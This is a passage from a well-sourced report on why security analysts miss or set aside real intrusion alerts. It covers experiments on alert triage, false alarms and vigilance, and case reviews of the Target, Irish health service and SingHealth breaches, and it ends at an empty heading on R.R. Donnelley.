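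The tier-2 analyst who helped design the process also labelled the 50 alerts. Since the researchers knew where the planted attacks came from, this mainly affects the harmless alerts, where a "correct" answer means one that this analyst agreed with.

All of the attacks involved malware, so the results may not apply to an intruder using a stolen password. 11% of the alerts were true, a far higher share than in most real queues. The researchers expected each alert to take about ten minutes, compared with the four that Expel reports for triage, but they didn't measure whether the process slowed people down.

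### Planting attacks with SAIBERSOC

Kersten and colleagues planted the attacks with a tool that Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues built for testing SOCs (*SAIBERSOC*, 2020). The tool draws on a library of network traffic recordings, each covering one phase of an attack, such as scanning for weak machines or contacting a control server. It joins several recordings into a complete attack, in the order a real intruder would follow, and changes the network addresses so that the victim appears to be on the monitored network.

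The tool then feeds this traffic to the SOC's sensor, either live or mixed with a recording of ordinary traffic. The detection rules raise alerts as they would for a real attack. Because the tool records the attacker's and victim's addresses, it can automatically check whether an analyst's report names the right ones. Rosso and colleagues compare this to LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, which also looks for rare events without knowing how many it has missed.

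The researchers tested the tool on 124 students in 63 groups, who had 50 minutes to find two planted attacks in recorded university traffic. One attack imitated the Mirai botnet and set off several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and set off only one. About half of the groups saw every alert that the default rules produced. For the rest, they switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules, removing alerts about things like chat software that the university didn't need to monitor.

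This roughly tripled the odds that a group would report the Exim attack, even though every group saw the same Exim alert. It made no clear difference for Mirai. Harmless alerts can therefore make an important alert harder to find, even if analysts judge every harmless one correctly.

However, this may not be evidence about false closures. Groups with the more cluttered queue may never have opened the Exim alert. The students also knew there would be at least one attack, and lost nothing by reporting harmless activity. Only 48 of their 162 reports were about the planted attacks.

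Vieane, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinated Displays to Assist Cyber Defenders*, got a result much like that of Kersten and colleagues by changing the software instead of the procedure. They analysed the work of 44 novices who each judged 45 alerts on a simulated Air Force network. Ten were threats, 30 were harmless, and five were easy threats used to check whether participants were paying attention. A threat had to match four to six pieces of evidence, spread over several tabs. Each harmless alert lacked one piece of the evidence needed to count as a threat, so a participant who stopped checking early could easily get it wrong.

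For half of the participants, clicking on an alert highlighted the network traffic from around the same time. This group found a median of 9.5 of the ten threats and finished in 44 minutes, compared with 8.5 threats and 86 minutes for those who searched by hand. Both groups correctly dismissed a median of 27 of the 30 harmless alerts. The researchers hadn't expected accuracy to change, since everyone had access to the same information. As in Eindhoven, directing people to the relevant evidence helped them recognise attacks and made little difference to harmless alerts. Some false closures may happen because the evidence is tedious to collect.

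### Testing the "cry wolf" theory

Missed attacks are often attributed to people learning to disbelieve all alerts after too many false alarms. Layman and Roden (2023) tested this explanation in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, using volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mostly recruited through computing mailing lists and security courses. They analysed results from 51 people, who each played a junior analyst and judged 50 alerts.

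All the alerts were about "impossible travel", which means two sign-ins to the same account from cities too far apart to travel between in that time. Roden and Layman based them on real alerts from the university (*Cry Wolf*, 2020). In one true alert, the sign-ins came from Seattle and Moscow within two hours, and both used ordinary internet providers. In one false alarm, they came from Miami and London within an hour, but the Miami connection was from a mobile phone. A phone abroad may connect through its home country, so its owner could have been in London all along.

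Other false alarms came from rented servers, journeys that were only just possible, and VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else. A handbook explained these possibilities, so participants had innocent readings available and had to decide which fitted the data. They didn't always lean towards innocence. Several of the alerts they most often got wrong were harmless ones involving mobile phones, possibly because they had forgotten the handbook's line about phones.

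One group saw 25 true alerts and 25 false alarms. The other saw 7 true alerts and 43 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 86%.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The two groups' sensitivity didn't differ significantly, and the group with the 86% false-alarm rate took about 40% longer. Under the simplest form of the cry-wolf theory, that group should have missed more attacks and probably dismissed alerts faster. One participant in the 86% group saw only a few alerts that definitely needed escalating, but "escalated many more than that so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

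The drop in precision is mostly a result of the mix of alerts rather than worse judgement. Suppose someone escalates 80% of true alerts and 25% of harmless ones. With 25 of each, about 76% of their escalations would be true. With seven true alerts and 43 harmless ones, the same person, no worse at the task, would get 34%. Both percentages are close to the medians in the table. The groups also judged about the same share of alerts correctly, 75% and 76% on average.

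The sensitivity result is fairly weak evidence and can't rule out a moderate effect of false alarms. There were only seven true alerts, so missing one more lowers a person's score by 14 percentage points. The 50% group had the higher average (0.78, against 0.69 for the 86% group) but the lower median. If false alarms had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up about one time in ten.

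It also gave participants little chance to learn to dismiss alerts. The researchers didn't tell them how reliable the alarms were or whether their decisions were right, so they had no confirmation that the alerts they dismissed were false. The session took less than an hour. One alert in seven was true, whereas a real analyst can go for weeks without seeing an attack. Layman and Roden suggest that false alarms may reduce sensitivity only when true alerts are very rare.

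### Worse judgement or a stricter standard

Someone who starts missing more attacks may have become worse at telling hostile activity from harmless activity, or may be as good at it as before but want more evidence before escalating. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each alert looks more or less suspicious to the analyst. True alerts tend to look more suspicious than harmless ones, but there is some overlap. Ability is how far apart the two kinds of alert are on this scale, and the threshold is how suspicious an alert has to look before the analyst escalates it. The usual measure of ability is called d′ ("d-prime"):

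d′ = z(share of true alerts escalated) − z(share of harmless alerts escalated)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The analyst in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts escalated 80% of true alerts and 5% of harmless ones. These rates convert to 0.84 and −1.64, so d′ is about 2.5. The table shows two ways this analyst could get worse at catching attacks, assuming both kinds of alert follow bell curves of the same width.

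| | True alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analyst | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Same ability, stricter threshold | 56% | 1% | 2.5 |
| Same threshold, less ability | 56% | 5% | 1.8 |

Both changes raise the false-closure rate from 20% to 44%, but they need different remedies. A manager can ask the stricter analyst to escalate more alerts, though tier 2 will then have more harmless ones to review. An analyst with less ability needs better information, training or rest. To tell which problem an analyst has, the manager needs to know how many harmless alerts the analyst escalates as well as how many attacks they miss.

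A strict threshold for escalating alerts can be reasonable. Suppose that missing an attack does 100 times as much harm as a needless escalation. If one alert in 1,000 is true, escalating is worthwhile only when the evidence is at least ten times as likely under an attack as under an innocent explanation. If one in seven is true, as in the group that saw 86% false alarms, the analyst should escalate unless the evidence is more than 16 times as likely under an innocent explanation. So even that group had good reason to escalate doubtful alerts. A test with 14% true alerts may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave when the share is far lower.

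The same theory helps to explain the Eindhoven results. On the harmless alerts that had labels, each group made three mistakes in 56, which suggests that the process improved analysts' ability to tell true alerts from false ones without changing their threshold for escalating. But analysts also judged 150 unlabelled alerts that didn't come from the planted attacks. Those using the process escalated 25 out of 300 times, compared with 15 out of 300 for the others. The difference could be chance, or the process may have made people slightly more willing to escalate. If all of these alerts were harmless, a lower threshold alone would have raised detection from 66% to about 74%. Detection rose to 89%, so better ability probably accounts for most of the improvement.

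### Rare attacks and long watches

Other experiments have found that people do miss targets more often when targets are rarer. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) had 24 volunteers watch a screen of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. A new line appeared every 3.75 or 7.5 seconds, and the volunteers had to press the space bar within three seconds if it matched one already on the screen. A match appeared in 5% of updates for half the volunteers and in 20% for the rest.

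| Share of matches detected | Slow updates | Fast updates |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in 5% of updates | 89% | 56% |
| Matches in 20% of updates | 89% | 77% |

Rarity made a difference only at the faster pace, and this interaction fell just short of statistical significance. Detection stayed at around 80% for the first half hour, then dropped to 69% in the last ten minutes. Each condition had only six people, so some of the changes rest on very few matches. For example, with slow updates and rare matches, detection fell from 96% to 75% between the third and fourth periods, or five more misses out of 24.

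This is good evidence that attention declines, but the task involved no innocent readings. Participants were comparing numbers, and those who missed a match presumably failed to notice it in time, rather than noticing it and explaining it away. They pressed the space bar wrongly less than 1% of the time, and the researchers didn't analyse those errors further, so we can't tell from the results whether participants became less able to recognise matches or needed more evidence before responding.

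Sawyer and colleagues suggest limiting shifts on such tasks to 30 minutes. They also consider inserting artificial attacks to keep people alert, though this tends to increase false alarms. Conversely, an attacker could flood a network with activity that sets off alerts but is easy to recognise as harmless. Real attacks would then make up a smaller share of the queue, and analysts might be more likely to miss them.

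Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested much rarer attacks. Participants did clerical work on 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, when each person received only about three. They call this a "prevalence paradox": as filters improve, attacks become rarer and people get worse at catching those that remain. Filters can still reduce the number of successful attacks. If a filter cut attacks to a twentieth of their previous number, people would have to miss them 20 times as often for the same number to succeed.

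This experiment is the best evidence that Layman and Roden's 86% false alarms weren't enough to produce the effect. The two tasks were quite different, though, because an office worker reading email is mainly doing something else, while a SOC analyst opens each alert to decide whether it is an attack.

The rarity of attacks may also stop people from learning what one looks like. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012) trained 38 people to pick out threats among network events. Training had ten rounds of 25 events each. Every round contained three threats (12%) for 20 of the participants and 13 (52%) for the other 18. An event was a threat if it came from a user outside the company and had also set off an alert, but participants had to work out this rule themselves. After each round they learned how many threats they had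 caught and missed, but not which ones.

Everyone then took the same test, in which eight of 25 events were threats. People who had trained with many threats caught 81% of the threats in the test, compared with 37% for those who had trained with few. The second group wrongly flagged fewer harmless events, 4% against 8%, though this difference wasn't significant.

A stricter threshold can explain only a small part of this gap. If the group trained on many threats had kept the same ability but become strict enough to flag only 4% of harmless events, it would still have caught about 70% of threats. Participants' notes suggest why the group trained on few threats did so much worse. Its members often relied on whether the description contained the word "malicious", which was not a reliable sign, and tended to overlook whether there was an alert, one of the two things that defined a threat. Dutt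 and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the answers and also found that the two groups had similar thresholds but paid attention to different things.

An analyst who learns the job from a queue with almost no attacks could have the same problem. Training on planted attacks might help, but could also cause more needless escalations. Dutt and colleagues' model predicts that if only 4% of events were threats, people trained on many threats would catch 76% of threats and wrongly flag 16% of harmless events. People trained on few threats would catch 46% and wrongly flag 4%. In a real SOC, where nearly all alerts are harmless, a fourfold increase in needless escalations would be a serious drawback.

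Someone with the right expertise can discard many false alarms without missing many more attacks. In *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, Sommestad and Hunstad (2013) attacked five computer networks over four days and compared the raw output of a detection system with what was left after an administrator had reviewed it. The review significantly increased the share of alarms that were real attacks, without significantly reducing the chance of detecting an attack. Attacks were frequent during the four days, so the conditions weren't much like months of quiet.

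### Giving examiners an innocent story

None of these experiments tested what happens when an analyst hears an innocent explanation before looking at the evidence. The closest experiment comes from digital forensics, where examiners search computers for evidence of wrongdoing. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same material from a work computer and told them that someone had leaked confidential information. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that some examiners also received background suggesting that the suspect was innocent. Others heard that the suspect had sided with workers in a wage dispute, a weak hint of guilt, and others that the suspect had confessed. A control group got no background beyond the leak.

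Sunde and Dror counted how many of 11 relevant traces, such as emails, documents and chats, each examiner reported. Nobody found all 11, and two thirds found between five and eight. Examiners given the innocent background found the fewest, and those given the weak hint of guilt found significantly more. Those told about the confession found about as many as the control group.

The innocent story therefore seems to have affected what examiners noticed, before they reached any conclusion about the suspect. A SOC analyst who already knows about scheduled maintenance might overlook a log entry that the maintenance doesn't explain. If so, a second analyst who reviewed only the written notes couldn't correct the mistake, because the notes wouldn't include the entry.

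Some of the gap may have arisen because the hint of guilt made examiners search harder, rather than because the innocent story made them search less. The confession results are also hard to explain if people just find more when they expect guilt. Perhaps a confession makes further searching seem unnecessary, but the experiment didn't test this.

Examiners within the same group also disagreed a good deal about what was there. According to Criminal Legal News, they all worked alone and couldn't consult colleagues. The most consistent group scored 0.51 on a scale where anything below 0.667 counts as inadequate agreement. This much variation between individuals makes it difficult to say how large the effect of the background story was.

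The task also differs from triage in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Forensic examiners know there has been an incident and have one computer to study in depth, which should make them less likely to miss things. A tier-1 analyst has a few minutes and usually comes up with the innocent explanation alone, from experience with similar alerts. People may hold on to their own explanation more firmly than one they were given, but an analyst who thought of the explanation may also know how to check it.

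## The Target breach of 2013

After a breach, investigators know which alerts were true, as they would in an experiment with planted attacks, and can review how the security team handled them. The best-known case is Target, an American discount retailer. In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from its network. Target's security software detected part of the attack on 30 November, but the company began investigating only on 12 December, after the Justice Department contacted it.

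Nearly everything known about the alerts comes from Bloomberg Businessweek (2014) and Target itself. Businessweek spoke to more than ten former Target employees and eight other people with knowledge of the hack, and its account of the alerts rests on anonymous sources. Target gave its version in a press statement and in chief financial officer John Mulligan's (2014) *Written Testimony before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*.

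The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff say they based a third account, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), on media reports and published expert analyses. People often cite it as if it were an official finding. Its footnotes cite Businessweek for the alerts, so it doesn't corroborate the magazine's reporting on them.

### The sequence of events

| Date (2013) | Event | Source |
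|---|---|---|
| September or earlier | Intruders steal a contractor's login to Target's network | Senate Commerce Committee, from press reports |
| 12 November | Intruders enter the network | Mulligan |
| 15–28 November | Intruders put malware on a small number of payment terminals | Senate Commerce Committee, from press reports |
| Around 28 November | Symantec antivirus software flags suspicious behaviour on a server | Bloomberg Businessweek |
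| 30 November | Intruders install malware for sending the card data out; FireEye software raises alerts about the same server; a team in Bangalore warns Minneapolis | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| 2 December | Card data starts to leave; intruders install another version of the malware and FireEye raises more alerts | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| 12 December | The Justice Department tells Target about suspicious card activity | Mulligan |
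| 15 December | Target confirms the intrusion and removes the malware from nearly all its US registers | Mulligan |
| 19 December | Target tells the public | Mulligan |

The contractor was Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration company that used its login for billing and project management. The intruders reportedly stole the login by sending Fazio infected emails. Mulligan told senators he didn't know how the intruders got from the outer part of the network to the payment terminals. The malware they put there copied card details from a terminal's memory before the terminal encrypted them. Another program, on a Target server, then moved the stolen numbers out through the company's firewall. The second program set off the FireEye alerts.

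Target had begun installing FireEye's $1.6 million malware detector about six months earlier. The detector runs incoming files on virtual machines (simulated computers) and monitors what the files do, so it can catch malware that nobody has seen before. Target's security specialists in Bangalore monitored its systems around the clock and were supposed to notify the SOC in Minneapolis of anything suspicious. According to Businessweek, they notified the SOC on 30 November, and the SOC didn't react.

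Businessweek also wrote that the alerts on both days came before any card data had left the network. That fits the 30 November alerts but is doubtful for those on 2 December. According to analyses that the Senate staff cite, data began leaving on 2 December, the malware sent it only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the intruders updated the malware around midnight that night. If those times are right, the second round of alerts came after the first card numbers had left the network.

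### What Target said about the alerts

Target responded on the day Businessweek's article appeared. The Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014) quotes a spokeswoman, Molly Snyder, who said that a small amount of the intruders' activity had reached the security team and "was evaluated and acted upon". After interpreting it, she said, "the team determined that it did not warrant immediate follow up".

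Mulligan gave a similar account two weeks later, in testimony transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). When Senator Richard Blumenthal said Target should have discovered the breach earlier, Mulligan replied that the team had assessed the alerts as they came in, and that it assessed hundreds every day.

Target therefore admitted that its staff had looked at some of the intruders' activity and made a judgement about it. The trade press instead described Target as ignoring the alarms. Dark Reading, for example, quoted the same statement under the headline *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*. Businessweek's "Nothing happened" also leaves out the staff's judgement, although the result was much the same.

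Neither Snyder's statement for Target nor Mulligan's testimony mentioned FireEye, Bangalore or the dates of the alerts. Mulligan told senators that he had read the staff report and thought it "very well done", and he didn't dispute its account of the alerts. He testified that the activity reached "the SOC", probably meaning the one in Minneapolis, where Businessweek places Target's SOC.

No source identifies an innocent reading that the team adopted. The Senate staff come closest. They speculated that employees could have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", but didn't say what harmless cause the employees might have had in mind.

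The intruders had disguised the program on the server as part of BladeLogic, a legitimate product for managing data centres. An analyst who looked up the name could have concluded that FireEye had flagged a routine administration tool, which would be a typical benign true positive. But nobody has reported that an analyst at Target reasoned this way.

The team may have recognised the malware and given it low priority, rather than judging the alert harmless, because companies find ordinary malware on their machines all the time. Snyder's phrase "did not warrant immediate follow up" fits that decision at least as well as it fits closing the alert. She also said the activity was "acted upon", but didn't say how.

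A later inquiry may have found out, but the law firm Freshfields describes its 91-page report as apparently not public. After shareholders sued Target's directors and officers, the board appointed a retired judge and a law professor to investigate as a Special Litigation Committee. Business Insurance (2016) reports that they spent 21 months investigating and interviewed 68 people. The *Memorandum of Law of the Special Litigation Committee* (2016) dates their report to 30 March 2016.

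The committee recommended against pursuing the claims, and a judge dismissed the case. The committee was deciding whether suing Target's directors and officers was in the company's interest, not whether the analysts had made the right decision. It applied a legal standard that is highly deferential to directors and officers, according to the law firm Mintz (2016).

### Possible reasons for the decision

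The most popular explanation is that Target had too many alerts. Estimates of the number vary widely. Mulligan testified that software reduced more than a billion logged activities a day to a few hundred events for the SOC, which opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment. A former employee told the Star Tribune that the SOC saw between 10,000 and 50,000 alerts a day.

The employee and Mulligan were probably counting different things. At Expel's typical four minutes per alert, 10,000 alerts a day would take about 670 hours of work, and 50,000 would take about 3,300. A SOC in what the employee called "a tiny office" could not look at that many, so the employee's figure is probably the number before filtering. At the same rate, 300 events would take 20 hours, which several analysts could share. Mulligan's figure suggests that the team was busy but not overwhelmed, though it comes from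 a company defending its security record.

A high volume of alerts better explains why nobody opens an alert than why a team evaluates one and doesn't act on it. Target said its team evaluated the activity, and if Businessweek is right, the staff in Bangalore had already picked this alert out of the queue. A long queue could still have led the team to rush the evaluation.

Another possibility is that the staff didn't trust FireEye because it was new. Target had finished testing it in May and was still rolling it out. Two people familiar with the company's security told Businessweek that staff may have viewed it with some scepticism. The former employee who spoke to the Star Tribune thought that Target hadn't fully worked FireEye into its daily routines and would have needed another two years to get good at using it. But distrust of FireEye wouldn't explain why the Symantec alerts, which pointed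 to the same server, didn't prompt a closer look. Perhaps nobody connected them with the FireEye alerts.

The wording of the alert may have made it easier to dismiss. FireEye labelled the program "malware.binary", a generic name for malware it didn't recognise. Shane Shook and John Strand, two security experts with experience of FireEye, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* that security staff don't usually get excited about such alerts because they contain so little information. A program written for one victim is likely to get the generic label, so this is a weakness in a tool meant to catch new malware.

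The team had more than the label to go on. Businessweek's source, who had consulted on Target's investigation, said that each alert had FireEye's highest severity rating and that details soon followed, including the addresses of the servers where the intruders wanted the data sent. An analyst who waited for those details, or went back for them, would have had specific server addresses to check.

FireEye could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off, according to two people who audited the tool's performance after the breach. Shook and Strand said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers do the same, because the tool sometimes mistakes legitimate files for malware and can halt email and web traffic, though Target's choice is often presented as a blunder. Switching the function off left the decision to stop the malware to people,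 but it doesn't explain what they decided.

The hand-off between Bangalore and Minneapolis is harder to assess, because no published account describes what the Bangalore team wrote, how urgent it sounded or whether they asked for a reply. The Minneapolis SOC had also lost its manager in October, and Mulligan told senators that the company's data security teams reported to several different executives. An alert could therefore easily have reached someone without the authority to take a server offline during the busiest shopping week of the year. But Target said its team evaluated the activity, which makes it less likely that the warning was lost.

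Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, concluded in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) that Target "messed up its incident response". He described the outcome without choosing between these explanations. He added that his new company sold a product for this problem.

### The case for the analysts

Shook and Strand thought the criticism of Target's staff was unfair. Shook said that security teams are "bombarded with alerts" and can't respond to all of them, and called the failure "completely understandable". Strand said it was easy to paint Target as incompetent because the breach was so severe. Neither had inside knowledge of Target's alert queue, and they assumed from experience that Target received hundreds of similar alerts a day.

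Others were less forgiving. Mark Lanterman, who runs a computer forensics company, told the Star Tribune that Target's security was "light years ahead of any other retailer" and that, if Businessweek's account was right, the breach was "a human failure". Jeff Hall, a security consultant, agreed that the team probably didn't trust FireEye yet, but couldn't understand why nobody had raised the matter.

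Strand's point about severity is a version of the hindsight objection. Once the breach is known, the alerts that mattered look, in Businessweek's words, "impossible to miss", but the analysts had to pick them out from other alerts that looked similar. If Target really received 200 generic malware alerts a day, treating each one as an emergency would have meant about 6,000 emergencies in November, when only a few of the alerts came from this attack.

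Judging the decision fairly requires knowing how many other alerts that month had the same label and severity, and how many of those were harmless. Nobody has published those figures. Several readers of Schneier's blog made this point at the time, and one complained that they were all "conjecturing about Target's performance in a vacuum".

The objection applies less to the evidence that set this alert apart at the time. Two products from different companies had flagged the same server within days, FireEye had raised several top-severity alerts about it, and colleagues in Bangalore had thought it worth passing on. An analyst could have seen a reason to check that server without knowing about the stolen cards. The strength of that reason depends on how often such coincidences happened at Target, which is also unknown.

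Hindsight also affects estimates of what a better decision would have achieved. Businessweek claimed that if the team had responded when it was supposed to, the theft "never would have happened at all". In December, Target took three days to confirm the intrusion after hearing from the Justice Department. An equally long investigation starting on 30 November would have ended on 3 December, a day after data started to leave. It would probably have prevented most of the theft, which lasted almost two weeks, but not necessarily all of it.

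The estimate of three days may be too long, because the alerts identified a particular server. It may also be too short, because in December the authorities already had some of the stolen data, which left little doubt about the theft.

### Where the failure came

This was most likely a failure after escalation, one of the four ways to miss an attack. The software raised alerts, so an exclusion didn't cause the miss, and Target's statement that its team evaluated the activity rules out an alert that nobody looked at. If Businessweek's sources are right, the first team to see the alert passed it on correctly, and the failure was the second team's.

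Someone in Minneapolis could still have made a false closure by deciding that the program was harmless and closing the case. Establishing that would require the closing label or the analyst's reasons, and neither is public. The case is therefore poor evidence about how often tier-1 analysts accept innocent explanations. It does show that escalating an alert isn't enough if the next person can set it aside without a thorough check.

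Many retellings are more definite and give alert fatigue as the cause. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, lists the breach under FireEye's software and attributes the theft to false alerts. This explanation appeared as early as the day of Businessweek's article, when a blogger who writes as Dissent (2014) compared Target, in *Target ignored its own warning system*, with Neiman Marcus, where staff had reportedly taken alarms for false positives.

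The evidence for alert fatigue at Target consists of outside experts' assumptions, one former employee's estimate of the number of alerts, and the Senate staff's conditional guess. None of it comes from the people who evaluated the alert. Fatigue may well have contributed, but a rested analyst with few alerts to review could have made the same decision after mistaking the program for BladeLogic or everyday malware.

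## Other breach inquiries in which alerts were seen and set aside

Why Target's analysts set the alerts aside has never become public. Other inquiries reveal more about analysts' reasoning because investigators obtained emails or testimony from the people involved. Reviews of attacks on Ireland's health service and on SingHealth, a healthcare group in Singapore, describe staff who saw signs of an intruder and did too little about them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made a similar finding about R.R. Donnelley, a business communications company. By contrast, analysts at the US State Department investigated an alert from a rule that had raised false alarms before, and uncovered a Chinese espionage operation.

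Most people in these cases recognised that something might be wrong but decided that it needed no urgent action. Hardly anyone is on record as believing that the activity was innocent.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

On 14 May 2021, criminals used Conti ransomware to encrypt files on the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. The HSE switched off all its IT systems, many hospital staff went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, draws partly on emails that staff and suppliers exchanged in the week of the attack.

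The attackers got in on 18 March, when an employee opened an infected Excel file. On 31 March, antivirus software on that employee's computer detected Cobalt Strike, which lets someone control a machine remotely, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords. Security testers and ransomware groups both use these tools. The HSE had set the antivirus software to record threats without blocking them, and nobody investigated.

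On 7 May the attackers moved on to the HSE's servers, and from there to hospitals on the same national network. Over the following week, four organisations saw signs of the attack. PwC doesn't name the hospitals.

| Organisation | Warning | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital C | Antivirus alerts for Cobalt Strike, 10 May | Asked its security supplier whether to worry | Ransomware encrypted systems |
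| HSE | Emails from its security supplier, 12 and 13 May, and from Hospital A, 12 May | Ran scans, asked for servers to be restarted, looked into Hospital A's report | Ransomware encrypted systems |
| Hospital A | Alerts about malicious activity, 11–12 May | Hired incident responders, reset 4,500 passwords, changed its firewall | No ransomware |
| Department of Health | Call from its security supplier, 13 May | Contacted the national cyber security centre, hired incident responders, installed new detection software | Ransomware blocked on most systems |

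Staff at Hospital C noticed activity on a domain controller, a server that checks users' passwords and permissions on a Windows network. They suspected the activity was malicious and asked the supplier whether the alerts warranted concern. The supplier replied that the antivirus software had handled the threat, so "the risk is low here", and the hospital didn't investigate further. In fact, the software had detected Cobalt Strike on two of the hospital's systems but failed to quarantine the files.

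This is the clearest case of people assuming that a security tool had already dealt with the problem. The supplier's advice would have been poor even if the software had removed the files. Unless the hospital had arranged a security test, Cobalt Strike on a domain controller meant that an intruder already had extensive access, and deleting the program doesn't remove that access. The hospital's staff were right to be suspicious, but they dropped their suspicion because they thought the supplier knew better.

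The HSE's security operations team had less excuse for thinking the threat was over. Its antivirus software had detected Cobalt Strike on six servers on 7 May, but the team didn't know this until the HSE's supplier sent an email on 12 May with the subject "Threat Not Handled". The supplier asked for a full scan, and the team confirmed the same day that it had run the scans. On 13 May the supplier wrote again to report unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. The team asked the server staff to restart the machines.

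Scanning and restarting a computer are reasonable responses to an ordinary infection, but they don't reveal who installed an attack tool or what else that person can reach. The attackers had also set up the first infected computer so that their access would survive a restart. PwC concluded that the team lacked the expertise to understand what the detections meant, and that the HSE had no process to guide it. The HSE was already paying for an emergency response service but didn't call it.

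Late on 12 May, Hospital A told the HSE that attackers were in the hospital's network and seemed to be coming from the HSE. It asked about two network addresses in an email headed "Recognise these addresses??". The HSE established that both belonged to its own servers, but by lunchtime the next day it had wrongly decided that it was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around".

The HSE's staff agreed that there was an attack but got its direction wrong, so they did not accept an innocent explanation. The supplier's report of threats on the HSE's own servers, going back to 7 May, could have corrected them, but PwC found that they never connected those threats to the attack. Even their mistaken conclusion should have alarmed them, because it meant that an attacker in a connected hospital was threatening the whole health service. They didn't call in outside investigators or the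 national cyber security centre, and the ransomware ran about twelve hours later.

Hospital A had a better reason than Hospital C to think its problem was over. On 11 May its antivirus software had found the malware on several systems and deleted it. The hospital brought in investigators anyway. The attackers still accessed some of its data, but they didn't encrypt its systems.

PwC argues that a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption. This claim has some support, even though it was made in hindsight like those about Target, because two organisations stopped the same attackers in the same week. The HSE would have found this harder because it had more than 70,000 devices and no modern detection software, and the attackers had been inside for nearly two months. The Department of Health stopped the ransomware with about a day's notice, which might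 not have been enough for a network the size of the HSE's.

The HSE also had no SOC. Its three security teams had the equivalent of 15 full-time staff, two of them students, and most came from general IT work. One interviewee told PwC that security "is not in my job description but I do it part time". This makes the case better evidence of what happens when nobody is trained to read alerts than of how trained analysts read them.

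### SingHealth, 2018

Staff at SingHealth's technology provider, by contrast, held back because they thought they needed proof of a breach before they could report one.

Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, intruders stole personal data on 1.5 million SingHealth patients and the medicine records of 160,000 of them. The intruders specifically targeted the records of Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong (Lim, 2019, *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated*). The company Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS) ran the database. The government appointed a Committee of Inquiry, which heard 37 witnesses over 22 days.

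The first signs had appeared in January. IAPP's *Security incident involved in SingHealth data breach never reported* summarises testimony from a member of the computer emergency response team that several workstations had sent suspicious queries to the SingHealth database and that nobody reported it. Ernest Tan, a senior manager at IHiS, testified that the standard procedure allowed staff to report an incident only after "an actual breach" or the successful compromise of a critical system. He also said nobody had tried to find out where the workstations were or whether they carried malware.

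Under that reading of the procedure, staff had to confirm a compromise before reporting it, but nobody did the work that could have confirmed one. This is an extremely strict threshold for escalating. It can leave an attack unreported, just as a false closure does, even when the analyst thinks an attack is quite likely and has not accepted an innocent explanation.

Much the same thing happened in the summer. PortSwigger's *Inadequate staff training and cyber defenses were main cause of disastrous leak* reports that the Committee praised IT staff for noticing unauthorised access to servers, but found that they hadn't recognised how serious it was. The Committee also found that the two officials in charge of handling and reporting incidents had misunderstood what counted as an incident and when to report it.

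Tan, SingHealth's designated response manager, was one of them. HRD's *SingHealth cyber-attack inquiry* quotes his testimony that he thought, "If I report the matter, what do I get?" and concluded that he would "simply get more people chasing me for more updates". He also believed that raising the alarm was senior management's job. He didn't meet senior managers about the attack until 9 July, five days after the last known theft.

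Few analysts would admit in a research interview to weighing whether to report in this way. But Tan gave several reasons, which point to different remedies. A clearer definition of an incident would help someone who misunderstood the procedure, but would do little for someone who expected reporting to bring only extra work. A witness at a public inquiry may also find it easier to blame a procedure than to admit a misjudgement, so we can't tell from the testimony which reason mattered most.

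Singapore's Ministry of Health defends the staff in *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System*, pointing out that hospital systems process millions of queries a day. Some are always unusual, and most of those turn out to be legitimate when investigated. The attackers also erased their traces. The Edge Malaysia's *SingHealth hacker's 'sophisticated' malware fooled even top anti-virus experts* (2018) reports that the solicitor-general told the inquiry the malware had tricked experts at a leading antivirus company.

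These are good reasons for failing to identify the malware but weaker reasons for not reporting the activity, because staff who can't tell what they are looking at need help more. The ministry also says that the IHiS team blocked the suspicious connections and that no further theft was detected after 4 July. So the people closest to the database treated the activity as dangerous enough to stop, while the person responsible for reporting it held back.

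### R.R. Donnelley, 2021

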